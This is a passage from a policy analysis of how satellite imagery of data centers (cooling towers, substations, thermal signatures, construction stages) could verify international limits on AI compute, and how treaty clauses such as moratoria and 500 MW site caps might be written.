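| 100 | 100 kW | A few small air-conditioning units with outdoor condensers | Similar packaged units are on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it has a lot of cooling for a small building. It needs only about 2,000 m² of floor. Cooling towers make economic sense only for heat loads above about 5 to 10 MW, so ordinary buildings of that size seldom have them. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones.

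A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents has no cooling towers. It can use the same long, box-shaped chillers as a hospital, which would not look odd on a mid-size commercial building. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and, from outside, looks like many other things with an air conditioner.

Electricity records, if a government could get them, would have the same problem. Data centers draw a high, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A 100 kW data center would be one of millions of commercial customers with similar demand.

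Scher and Thiergart think developers could spread a training run over 6 MW clusters. That is below the smallest size at which Clymer's program succeeded. It is also near the bottom of the range in which cooling towers are economic, so some of these clusters might have the telltale towers and others might not. Smaller facilities can also occupy part of an existing office or industrial building, which is one reason the Federation limited its study to hyperscale sites.

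### Dating construction

Satellite images are most useful while a data center is under construction. The Federation divides the work into eight stages: site clearing, planning of the data halls, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installation of the cooling and electrical equipment, and commissioning. Clearing and building alter large areas of ground, so an analyst can follow them even in fairly coarse images. Commissioning, when the operators test the equipment and bring it into service, changes the exterior much less.

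Free images are often good enough to track the early stages of construction. The European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only 10 m, but they photograph the same places frequently, and Epoch AI uses their images to date land clearing and the appearance of roofs. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* used Sentinel-2 to measure changes in plant cover and found a break at 19 sites where construction began between 2020 and 2025. Images can also show that construction has stopped. Epoch AI reports that in January 2025 Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

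The Federation tested images against a company's statements at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna Data Centers, the largest builder of data centers in the Middle East and North Africa, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground there on a site with 20 halls of 5 MW each. An image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, which supports the announcement. An image from 3 May, more than five months before Khazna announced the project, shows two fenced construction yards.

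On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. But an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and bare ground at the eastern end, and in an image from 22 August the frame was only nearing completion, with some of the foundation still exposed. The Federation concludes that the steel could not have been complete in April, though it allows that Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. Khazna's schedule was also optimistic. It first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for completion of the first phase.

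Khazna probably exaggerated for publicity. A freeze that exempted sites already under construction would give companies and governments a stronger reason to exaggerate. At Ajman, a few dated photographs were enough to expose Khazna's claim.

Cloud can delay this kind of check, as it did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. Radar satellites largely avoid that problem because they send out their own signal and record the echo. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025), a paper on a system for mapping the world from satellite data, notes that Europe's Sentinel-1 radar works through cloud and gives consistent measurements in places that are nearly always overcast. It also notes that one of the two Sentinel-1 satellites had a power failure in December 2021, which left gaps in coverage. Radar can track a building's shape in bad weather and at night, but it is less clear how well it can identify chillers or generators,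 and the Federation lists that question as a subject for further research.

A finished building may still be months away from running. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four halls at the Texas site as structurally complete and roofed but not confirmed as operating, because workers were still fitting them out. At the time, Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 421 MW, about half of its latest estimate. Without direct evidence of a start date, it often assumes that fitting out takes three months.

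### Estimating power capacity

#### Substations and turbines

The Federation identified three substations in an October 2025 image of xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That agreed with the utility's announcement of another 150 MW for the site, although the second substation turned out to be supplying 142 MW. The inference was sound, but it depended on a published figure for a similar substation nearby.

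Gas turbines allowed a more exact check. Local authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary turbines. In spring 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began dismantling the extra ones, and by July it had approval for 15 permanent turbines. A satellite image from October showed 12.

The photographs of the 35 turbines came from an aeroplane, and a foreign government could not rely on being allowed to fly over Memphis. The Federation thinks that satellite images could also have revealed the violation, and the October count supports this. The check was easy because the permit specified a number of turbines, which are large and stand outdoors. Showing that xAI had exceeded a limit on megawatts would have been much harder.

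#### Cooling equipment

For the same site, the Federation reports that Epoch AI's cooling calculations gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The basic idea is that a company would not normally install much more cooling than its computers need. To apply it, Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a statistical model that relates a unit's capacity to visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans and the space it occupies. It then uses this formula:

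IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

The method works well for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. The building has seven cooling towers with two fans each, and every fan is 5.5 m across. The model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW from these figures. The towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water per minute, according to a permit. The industry's usual conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every 3 gallons per minute, which gives 211.7 MW.

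Epoch AI could check its model against a known cooling capacity at only two sites, and the model was almost exactly right at both. Elsewhere it compared the model's results with other estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, and the results were 77% to 118% of those estimates. These comparisons probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. The specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

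Epoch AI believes that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. If so, a site estimated at 1 GW has about an 80% chance of truly being between 710 MW and 1.4 GW. This is precise enough to tell a 100 MW site from a gigawatt site, but often not to determine whether a site near 1 GW has broken a 1 GW cap.

Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building that size.

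Combining satellite images with other evidence helps because it gives analysts more estimates to compare. For each building at Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power, some from reports of the site's capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

#### From megawatts to chips

Turning a power estimate into an estimate of computing adds another uncertainty, because images don't show which chips a company has installed. Epoch AI usually infers the type from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* give its estimates for three large sites in northern China. The last column follows from the figures for power and computing:

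| Site | IT power (MW) | Chips assumed | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | Huawei Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 560 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 81,000 | 480 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | Nvidia H20 | 32,000 | 190 |

The Horinger and Zhangbei data centers have almost the same power, but Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has two and a half times as much computing, mainly because it assumes the two sites use different chips. Colossus 2 has more than six times as much computing per megawatt as Zhangbei. If Alibaba had secretly filled Zhangbei with better chips, the site could do several times as much work while looking the same from orbit.

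### Telling whether a site is running

The Federation thinks that ordinary images are poorly suited to monitoring a finished data center, since the outside hardly changes and parked cars show only that staff are probably there. Epoch AI has found a few better clues in high-resolution images. At Horinger, it judged that one building was operating in June 2025 because the cooling tower fans had coloured smears on them. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan appears in a different position in each colour. In March 2026, Epoch AI saw condensed water vapour above some of the same building's towers.

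An image of Zhangbei from December 2025 showed snow in the fan openings of some chillers on two of the buildings. Warm air from a working chiller would have melted the snow, so Epoch AI concluded that those chillers were idle and others were running. Such clues depend on the weather and the time of the photograph, and a few running fans do not show whether a hall is full or nearly empty.

Thermal imaging measures heat more directly, but images from older satellites are too coarse for this purpose. Thermal images from America's Landsat programme have a resolution of around 100 m, according to SatVu's *High resolution thermal data from space*, so a single pixel would cover five times the area of a 10 MW data center. SatVu, a London company that sells thermal images, offers a resolution of 3.5 m, at which the same building would cover about 160 pixels.

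In December 2025 SatVu (2025) released a thermal image of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas. The company says the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts were active. If so, a government could use thermal images to learn when a new hall starts up or whether an operator has shut down an old one. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) promises investors that they can learn when a site goes live, often days or weeks before an announcement.

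These claims come from a company that sells images, and the Texas image supports them only weakly. SatVu described it as revealing activity in near real time, but Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that it came from the company's first satellite, HotSat-1, before its camera failed. That satellite worked only from June to December 2023, according to eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu*, so the image was about two years old or more. The Rockdale site also mines bitcoin. The image shows that a satellite can see the heat pattern of a large computing site, which would include an AI data center, but it doesn't provide a way to tell an AI data center from a bitcoin mine.

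SatVu launched a replacement, HotSat-2, on 30 March 2026. SatVu's *First light, real insight* presents early images of energy sites, including one of an oil refinery in Santiago de Cuba taken on 25 April, two days before the Cuban government announced that the refinery had restarted. That timing makes it a more useful demonstration. A similar test on an AI data center, checked against the operator's records, would be better evidence.

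Thermal satellites are also a poor tool for searching. Each SatVu image covers 16 km², so photographing all of China once would take about 600,000 images, and clouds block infrared light. A government would get more from pointing such a satellite at sites it already suspected.

### What the chips are computing

Cooling capacity gives a rough idea of whether a building is meant for AI. At Horinger, builders began clearing land for three zones at the same time, but only two later had the cooling capacity that Epoch AI associates with AI. The third may hold ordinary servers, which produce less heat per square meter. The Federation suggests that an analyst could also estimate the number of rack rows from images of the foundations taken before the roof goes on.

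Even the user of a data center can be hard to identify. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret terms, and several customers may share a site. Epoch AI guesses that ByteDance owns and uses the chips at Bayin Ulanqab, but labels this guess speculative. An agreement that restricted particular developers would therefore be very hard to check with images.

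A training run is hard to detect by intercepting communications because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the traffic between chips stays on the data center's internal network. The traffic that crosses the site boundary, such as downloads of training data and uploads of finished models, is modest and irregular, and an operator could hide it or cut the training network off from the internet. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, even from an underground site that no satellite could photograph. But they would have to be nearby, and they would detect only the cooling machinery, not what the chips were doing.

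## Which AI limits could be checked this way, and how would they be written?

Satellites show buildings, cooling equipment and power supplies, so negotiators who plan to check a limit only from outside have to write it in those terms. Four kinds of limit could be written this way. Most of the hardest disputes would be about definitions, and sharper images would not settle those disputes.

### Four limits on buildings and power

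| Limit | Unit | Visible evidence | Likely disputes | Existing and half-built sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction moratorium | A new or enlarged data center | Cleared land, foundations, frames, added cooling | When work began; whether the building is a data center | Finished sites keep running; unfinished ones need a rule |
| Facility power cap | Megawatts at one site | Cooling units, substations, turbines | Which buildings form one site; estimates close to the cap | Sites already over the cap need an exemption or a cut |
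| National ceiling | Gigawatts in one country | The same equipment, added up over all sites | Sites that observers missed; sites abroad | Existing sites use up part of the total |
| Shutdown of named sites | A site on an agreed list | Still fans, cold roofs, dismantled equipment | Partial operation; chips moved elsewhere | Applies only to existing sites |

A moratorium is the easiest of the four to check because analysts can compare two images of the same place and look for building work without estimating megawatts.

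Checking a power cap requires an estimate of the site's power. Given Epoch AI's margin of error, and assuming that overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, an observer could be about 90% sure that a site exceeded a 500 MW cap only if the estimate was at least 700 MW. Under that standard, a site that actually had 600 MW would usually not be accused of a violation. Knowing the design of the buildings would help. Each building at Stargate Abilene has about 147 MW of facility power, so three have about 441 MW and four have about 588 MW. An observer could therefore check a 500 MW cap there by counting buildings.

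The choice between IT power and facility power also matters for sites near the cap. In early November 2026, Epoch AI put the DayOne Nusajaya data center in Malaysia at 473 MW of IT power. Total facility power is usually 20–50% higher, which would be 570 to 710 MW. The site would therefore comply with a 500 MW cap only if the cap applied to IT power.

Existing sites would be the main obstacle to agreeing on a cap. In the same data, every site above 500 MW of IT power was in the United States, while the largest of the three Chinese sites described earlier had 221 MW. If the agreement exempted existing sites, the United States would keep giant data centers that China could not match. If it didn't, only the United States would have to cut back, as far as public data show. SALT I also froze unequal numbers, but only for five years.

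A national ceiling avoids arguments over where one site ends and another begins, because moving 100 MW from one campus to another doesn't change the total. Errors in individual site estimates would also partly cancel out. But a missed site would make the total too low, and public researchers have found less than half of the world's AI computing capacity. Albert Wenger's proposal on Continuations would limit only the gigawatts that the United States and China add, so observers could watch for construction without first counting existing sites.

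A national ceiling also needs a rule for which country's total includes a foreign site. Observers can tell which country a building stands in, but often not who uses it. Counting by territory is therefore the practical choice, although it would let American and Chinese companies build in third countries. Wenger would even let other nations build more so that they could serve their own populations.

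Shutting down named sites has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty, which listed the ships each navy had to scrap. Switching off a data center is harder to verify than scrapping a ship. Snow in a chiller's fan openings shows that it was idle on one day, but the operator could restart it the next. A better clause would require the owner to take down the cooling equipment and disconnect the substation, which would be visible and slow to reverse. The owner could still truck the chips to another building.

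Satellites can also detect the construction of chip factories, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, so governments could write a similar moratorium on building them.

### Limits that need access

Many AI safety proposals would limit what developers do with their chips. For example, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By the paper's calculation, 16 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would take two years to reach that total. On the same assumptions, a 500 MW site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 34 minutes.

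No satellite could pick out that half hour from a year of ordinary work. Outside observers could calculate only the most such a site could do in a year, about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, or 16,000 times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore require developers to report any run above 10^22 FLOP in advance, along with all its code and data, and to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility.

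A rule on what a cluster may be used for has the same problem. It might allow a company to answer customers' questions with an existing model but not to train a new one, and both activities use the same chips and produce heat. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors at first have ongoing physical access to the chips so they can tell the two apart.

Restrictions on research are even harder to check, because developing an important idea may take only a few people and ordinary computers. The draft treaty proposes to check its research ban through interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside selected organisations. Scher and colleagues admit that small efforts might still escape notice.

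Governments would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. After training, foreigners can test a model only if its developer has released it to the public, and they may not know that a private model exists. Spies or whistleblowers might expose a violation of any of these rules, but a government could not count on them to show that none had occurred.

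### Defining an AI data center

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers in the United States until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and other matters. The bill is domestic, and the Secretary of Energy could enforce it with subpoenas and inspections, but its definition of an AI data center raises most of the problems that treaty negotiators would face.

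To count as one AI data center under the bill, a group of buildings and equipment must meet three conditions:

1. It stands on a single site or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites".
2. It has a single owner or operator, or several under common control.
3. Either its users develop or run AI models "at scale", or it has more than 20 MW of power capacity and suitable equipment. Suitable equipment means racks that can each receive at least 20 kW, or a system that cools the hardware with liquid.

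The bill doesn't define "at scale".

In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge argues that the definition is too broad, because ordinary corporate and cloud data centers can also exceed 20 MW and 20 kW per rack, and AI made up only about a quarter of all data center work in 2025. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a moratorium "risks rationing access to digital services".

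Purser is right about the overlap. A 20 kW rack can power about 20 H100s, but a company might install such a rack for work unrelated to AI. Within the United States, Congress could narrow the definition by raising the threshold for racks or by relying more on how companies use the site. Those changes would not help foreign observers, who can see neither the racks nor their use. They could check the bill's tests for the location of the buildings and, roughly, their total power.

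A treaty could count every large data center, whatever it is used for. This would also cover facilities that aren't used for AI, but a high threshold would reduce the harm, since few ordinary businesses need hundreds of megawatts in one place. Some bitcoin mines do, and the treaty would have to count them too.

The other possibility is to use cooling as a sign of AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that cooling may distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings in satellite images, but that it is doubtful satellites can separate AI data centers from others. Epoch AI similarly used cooling to tell the zones at Horinger apart. A treaty might then count only buildings with more than a stated amount of cooling per square metre.

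Negotiators would have trouble choosing that amount. Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW example works out at 5 kW per square metre. Khazna described its Ajman project as optimised for AI, and the Federation of American Scientists gives it 100 MW on a footprint of 100,000 m², or 1 kW per square metre. The first figure covers a building's floor and the second may cover a whole site, so they aren't strictly comparable. A company could also stay below the threshold by spreading its racks out in a bigger building.

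### Split and linked sites

A cap on each site gives companies a reason to split one large site into several smaller ones, at least on paper. The Moratorium Act therefore adds together connected sites under common control. But two unrelated landlords could each put up a 19 MW building on neighbouring plots and rent both to the same AI company. Neither building would reach the bill's 20 MW threshold. Regulators could still argue that the tenant operates both, or that each is used for AI at scale, but they would need to see the contracts.

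Foreign observers usually won't have the contracts, and a government that wanted to help its companies evade a cap could make the owners look unrelated. Distance is a better test because anyone can measure it on an image. Epoch AI's 10 km rule of thumb applies only to buildings that share an owner or operator. Dropping that condition would make the rule checkable but cruder. For example, it would count the Meta, Amazon and Microsoft data centers in the business park at New Albany, Ohio, as one site.

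A distance rule can also join distant sites into one. If A is 9 km from B, and B is 9 km from C, a simple 10 km rule counts all three as one site even though A and C may be 18 km apart. Negotiators could avoid this by capping the total inside any circle of a fixed width.

Distance doesn't settle how to treat separate sites that work together. Scher and colleagues treat chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to share work. They also forbid owners from breaking up clusters to escape the rules. That definition could work with inspectors and a register of chips, but a fibre cable under a road can't be seen from outside, and finding one would not prove that two sites were training one model. Governments that rely on satellites would have to accept this gap in a site cap or choose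 a national ceiling, which would apply however the sites were linked.

### New chips in old buildings

The Moratorium Act would ban both the construction of AI data centers and the upgrading of existing ones. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes the House bill of June 2026 as covering new data centers and "the expansion of existing data centers". "Upgrading" is presumably broader than "expansion", since a company that replaces its old chips with better ones has upgraded its data center but may not have expanded it.

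An American inspector could compare invoices and serial numbers from before and after the chips were replaced. A satellite would show the change only if the new chips needed more power, and therefore more chillers, generators or transformers. A treaty without inspectors could therefore keep the power of existing sites roughly constant by banning new outdoor equipment, but it could not keep their computing constant.

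Companies can also turn other buildings into data centers. In April 2026 the Maine legislature passed a bill to bar new data centers with loads of 20 MW or more until November 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it made no exception for a project already under way at a former mill in Jay, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*.

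A conversion like the one at Jay skips several of the stages that are easiest to see from orbit, because the foundations, frame and roof are already there. An old mill may also have a large power connection already. The main outward sign would be the arrival of cooling equipment and generators. A moratorium on new buildings alone would not cover such projects, so it should also ban installing data center cooling at existing buildings.

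### The start of construction

Under the Moratorium Act, construction "may not commence or proceed". This wording makes a definition of "commence" almost unnecessary, because work has to stop at every site, however far along it is. It would also suit satellite monitoring, since any visible progress after the cut-off date would be a violation.

The objection to a freeze is its cost to projects that companies have already begun. Mills (2026) told Maine's legislators that she would have signed their bill if it had exempted the project at Jay, which the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce supported. An international freeze would put far more money at risk. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for construction and the rest for computing equipment.

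If an agreement exempts projects that have started, the definition of "started" matters. The Federation of American Scientists calls "breaking ground" a subjective term. At Ajman, a rule that counted site preparation as the start would give a start date at least 11 months earlier than a rule that required complete foundations.

Epoch AI's history of Huawei Horinger shows how much could depend on what counts as starting construction. Land clearing began across all three zones in October 2023. In August 2026 three of the AI buildings were operating, a fourth was structurally complete and a fifth was under construction, but work on Building 3 had not begun. If clearing land counted as starting, a freeze agreed that month would still have let Huawei build all of Building 3.

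Clearing land is also cheap, so a government that expected a freeze could clear a hundred fields and claim an exemption for each. A standing steel frame is a better test, because it costs much more and is easy to recognise in an image. Negotiators could also set the cut-off at a date before the talks became public, so that nobody had time to rush. The Washington Naval Treaty dated its halt from the opening day of the conference, and both sides could now check what was standing on a past date in archived satellite images.

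### Cooperative measures

Governments can make remote observation much easier without letting anybody in. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, propose this for nuclear weapons. They wanted an interim replacement for New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, which was about to expire and whose on-site inspections Russia no longer accepted. They define "cooperative technical means" as agreed steps that help the other side to monitor remotely, beyond a mere promise not to interfere. Several of their steps could be adapted to data centers:

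| Nuclear measure | Possible version for data centers | Benefit to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Notices when weapons or launchers change status | Notice before builders clear land or add cooling | Time to take a "before" picture |
| Exchange of data on numbers, types and places | A list of sites, with coordinates and equipment models | Known places to check, and better power estimates |
| Opening silo doors while a satellite passes | Leaving a hall without a roof for an agreed period | A view of the planned rows of racks |
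| Codes painted on mobile launchers and bombers | Numbers painted on cooling units | Protection against double counting |
| A fixed number of warheads for each launcher | A fixed number of megawatts for each cooling unit | No argument over actual use |

The site list would probably help most. Without one, an observer who finds an unknown data center has to show that it breaks some limit. If each party has promised to list every site above a certain size, leaving one out is itself a breach. Knowing the equipment models would also make the estimates more accurate, because observers could look up a cooling unit's specifications instead of inferring its capacity from its appearance.

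Counting rules have a good record in arms control. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many weapons it could carry, which was inaccurate but left little to argue about. With a similar rule for cooling towers, both sides would get the same number from the same photograph.

Under an agreement to shut down particular sites, an operator could turn off one data hall at an agreed time while a thermal satellite passed overhead. The other side would then know what that hall looks like when it is off.

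Morić and Korda would also let governments use commercial images. Governments can show these to the other party and to the public without revealing how good their spy satellites are, which would help convince third countries that may not trust secret evidence.

New START offers some evidence that remote monitoring can work. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, the US State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. That is encouraging, but the United States could build on years of inspections and data exchanges. An AI agreement without inspectors would start with no such baseline.

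Displays can also mislead. Morić and Korda concede that a missile's exposed warheads might be decoys, though the display would still set an upper limit on the number of real warheads. An unroofed data hall would show how many racks its builders had planned for, but not which chips arrived later. Baker and colleagues suggest visiting a facility during construction to check its design and rule out hidden rooms, which would require a government to admit inspectors.

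### A model article for a 500 MW cap

A site cap is harder to draft than a moratorium because it requires both a measurement and a boundary. A short article for two countries could read:

> 1. Neither Party shall allow data centers with a total counted capacity above 500 MW inside any circle 10 km across, whoever owns or uses them.
> 2. Counted capacity is the cooling capacity of all outdoor equipment, using the Annex A values for each unit type and fan size. Spare and idle units count in full. A hall without visible cooling equipment counts as 5 kW per square metre of roof.
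> 3. Annex B lists the places that exceeded the limit on [a date before the talks], with their capacities. Halls whose frames stood on that date count as existing, and the Parties may complete them. No listed place may exceed its listed capacity.
> 4. Each Party may monitor this Article by national technical means. Neither Party shall jam, blind, damage or otherwise interfere with the other's means.
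> 5. Neither Party shall hide data centers, or their cooling and power equipment, from such monitoring. This ban covers established building practices, except at halls that paragraph 2 counts by roof area.
> 6. Twice a year, each Party shall give the other a list of its data centers above 50 MW, with their locations and cooling equipment. Each Party shall also give the other 60 days' notice before anyone clears land for such a data center or adds cooling to one.
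> 7. A Joint Commission shall meet within 14 days of a question from either Party. The other Party shall answer with documents, images or a display of the equipment to satellites. Work on the disputed equipment shall stop until the Parties settle the question or 90 days pass.

The article limits cooling capacity because cooling equipment is visible in the photographs. Cooling capacity normally lies between IT power and total facility power, so the cap would leave somewhat less than 500 MW for computers. The cap would be stricter for owners in hot places, who need more cooling for the same chips. Annex A would also be hard to negotiate, because an operator can sometimes get more cooling from a unit than its listed value.

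Roof area is a fallback for halls like Amazon's, which have no obvious fans outside. It also gives owners much less reason to move cooling indoors, because the limit would then count their roof area instead of their fans. The figure of 5 kW per square metre comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW example, and it would be too low for a building with several floors of AI chips.

Paragraphs 4 and 5 resemble clauses of SALT I, which Scher and colleagues also follow in their draft treaty. The main change is that paragraph 5 drops SALT I's exception for existing construction practices, because a country that already puts its substations indoors could use it to hide new ones. The pause in paragraph 7 is meant to prevent a repeat of Krasnoyarsk, where construction continued for several years while the two sides argued.

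#### First case: neighbouring campuses

Two companies build data centers 6 km apart, one with a counted capacity of 300 MW and the other with 280 MW, and a single AI developer rents both. When another government complains, the host government replies that the owners are unrelated and that each site is well under the 500 MW limit. The host is still in breach, because both data centers fit inside one 10 km circle and their total is 580 MW. The complaining government needs only a map to show that the sites count together, whereas a rule based on ownership would require it to prove a connection between the companies.

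If the second campus were 15 km away, both would be legal, even if a fibre link let the developer train one model on all the chips. The complaining government could ask for a wider circle when the parties next negotiated, but that would also cover more unrelated companies building near the same power lines.

#### Second case: replacement cooling towers

Suppose a site has sixteen cooling towers like the seven at Google's building in Omaha. Epoch AI's model puts each tower at about 30 MW, so the site's counted capacity is 481 MW. New images show eighteen towers, or 541 MW. The host says the two new towers replace two old ones that are worn out and disconnected.

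This may well be true, and a photograph of two still fans would not settle it. The question doesn't need to be settled, because idle units count in full under paragraph 2. The host is over the cap until the old towers come down, and if it gave no notice of the new ones, it has also broken paragraph 6. The commission could agree on a date by which workers would dismantle the old towers and leave the parts in the open for a satellite to photograph.

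If the host refused, the other side would have good reason to suspect more than worn-out equipment. Morić and Korda note that nuclear inspections rarely uncover direct violations, and they think a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of cheating. If the host agreed, the case would close with sixteen towers and 481 MW. The owner might have ordered the new towers for a hall full of new chips, but under the article, the other side would have no grounds to ask.

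## What do existing proposals and draft treaties ask for?

Most published plans for limiting AI by treaty call for inspectors from the start, or for chips that record and restrict their own use. Albert Wenger's proposed limit on new gigawatts comes closest to a rule that governments would check from outside, but he also wants inspectors. The fuller draft treaties would limit training runs and small groups of chips, which satellites can't check, and would use satellites mainly to look for large undeclared sites.

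Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and verification studies and sorted their measures into 34 categories, from kill switches in chips to interviews with researchers. No category covers limits on building data centers or on their power. The closest is a cap on chip production, which two of the eight include. The Moratorium Act would limit construction, but only inside the United States.

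### Wenger's limit on new gigawatts

Wenger's plan, a single blog post on Continuations, leaves out much of what negotiators would need, including how many gigawatts the United States and China could add, how long the limit would last and what would end it. Wenger gives more detail on checking, and borrows from the system behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states declare their nuclear sites, account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For AI, governments would declare data centers of a gigawatt or more and keep accounts of processors and memory chips. A new organisation could inspect the sites.

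The NPT is an odd precedent for a limit that governments could check by satellite, because the treaty's safeguards depend on inspectors. SALT I's freeze on missile silos is a closer precedent for the part of Wenger's plan that could begin without inspectors.

Declaring only gigawatt sites would also miss most of the capacity that Wenger wants to limit. In Epoch AI's latest figures, only Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have more than 1 GW of IT power, and together they account for about 15% of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI tracks. None of the three large Chinese sites described earlier comes near the threshold. A country could build 4.5 GW as five 900 MW sites without having to declare any of them. A national limit would need a much lower declaration threshold, such as the 50 MW in the model article above.

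Wenger is probably right that gigawatt data centers are easier to find than uranium enrichment plants. He also expects chips to be easier to account for than nuclear material, because their supply chain runs through only a few chokepoints. That is less certain for China, where two of those three large sites appear to run on Huawei's chips.

He thinks a limit would benefit both sides economically. In his view, AI has improved faster than businesses can adopt it, and each company keeps spending mainly because it would lose ground if it stopped alone. A joint limit would let revenue catch up. China would gain time to build domestic demand, and the United States could fix its energy policy. He accepts that the stock market would probably fall.

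If everyone gains in this way, neither government has much reason to cheat. But Wenger believes the next stage of the race depends on adding huge amounts of capacity. If that is correct, a country that secretly kept building could gain a great deal, and the limit would need better verification than the economic argument implies.

Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026) reprints questions that the AI policy writer Dean Ball put to supporters of a pause. He asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from paying for data centers, chip factories and AI laboratories in third countries. Satellites could count the sites that Wenger would let other nations build, but they wouldn't show who had paid for them. Ball also asks who would decide when the conditions for ending a pause had been met, and what would happen if the two governments disagreed.

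### The draft treaties and their thresholds

The draft treaties set limits by the size of the training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would ban AI systems, civilian or military, above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP and regulate those above 10^21.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligent AI, chose the same upper limit two years later in a draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They set it just below the size of the training runs behind leading models of August 2025, such as China's DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They wanted a margin because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. On past trends, the amount needed falls by about two-thirds each year. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the limit by mid-2025,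 and the draft would ban training them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

Other proposals would allow much larger runs. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the limit is 10^27 FLOP in both *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, since revised). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list its limit as 10^25 FLOP.

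| Proposal | Training runs banned above (FLOP) | Training runs regulated above (FLOP) | Speed banned above | Speed regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap treaty, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | None listed | None listed |
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 16 H100-equivalents |
| Pause Button | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
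| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Satellites could not check limits on training runs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls such thresholds "externally verifiable" on the grounds that outsiders can monitor the chips, but they would need access to the chips or to data from them.

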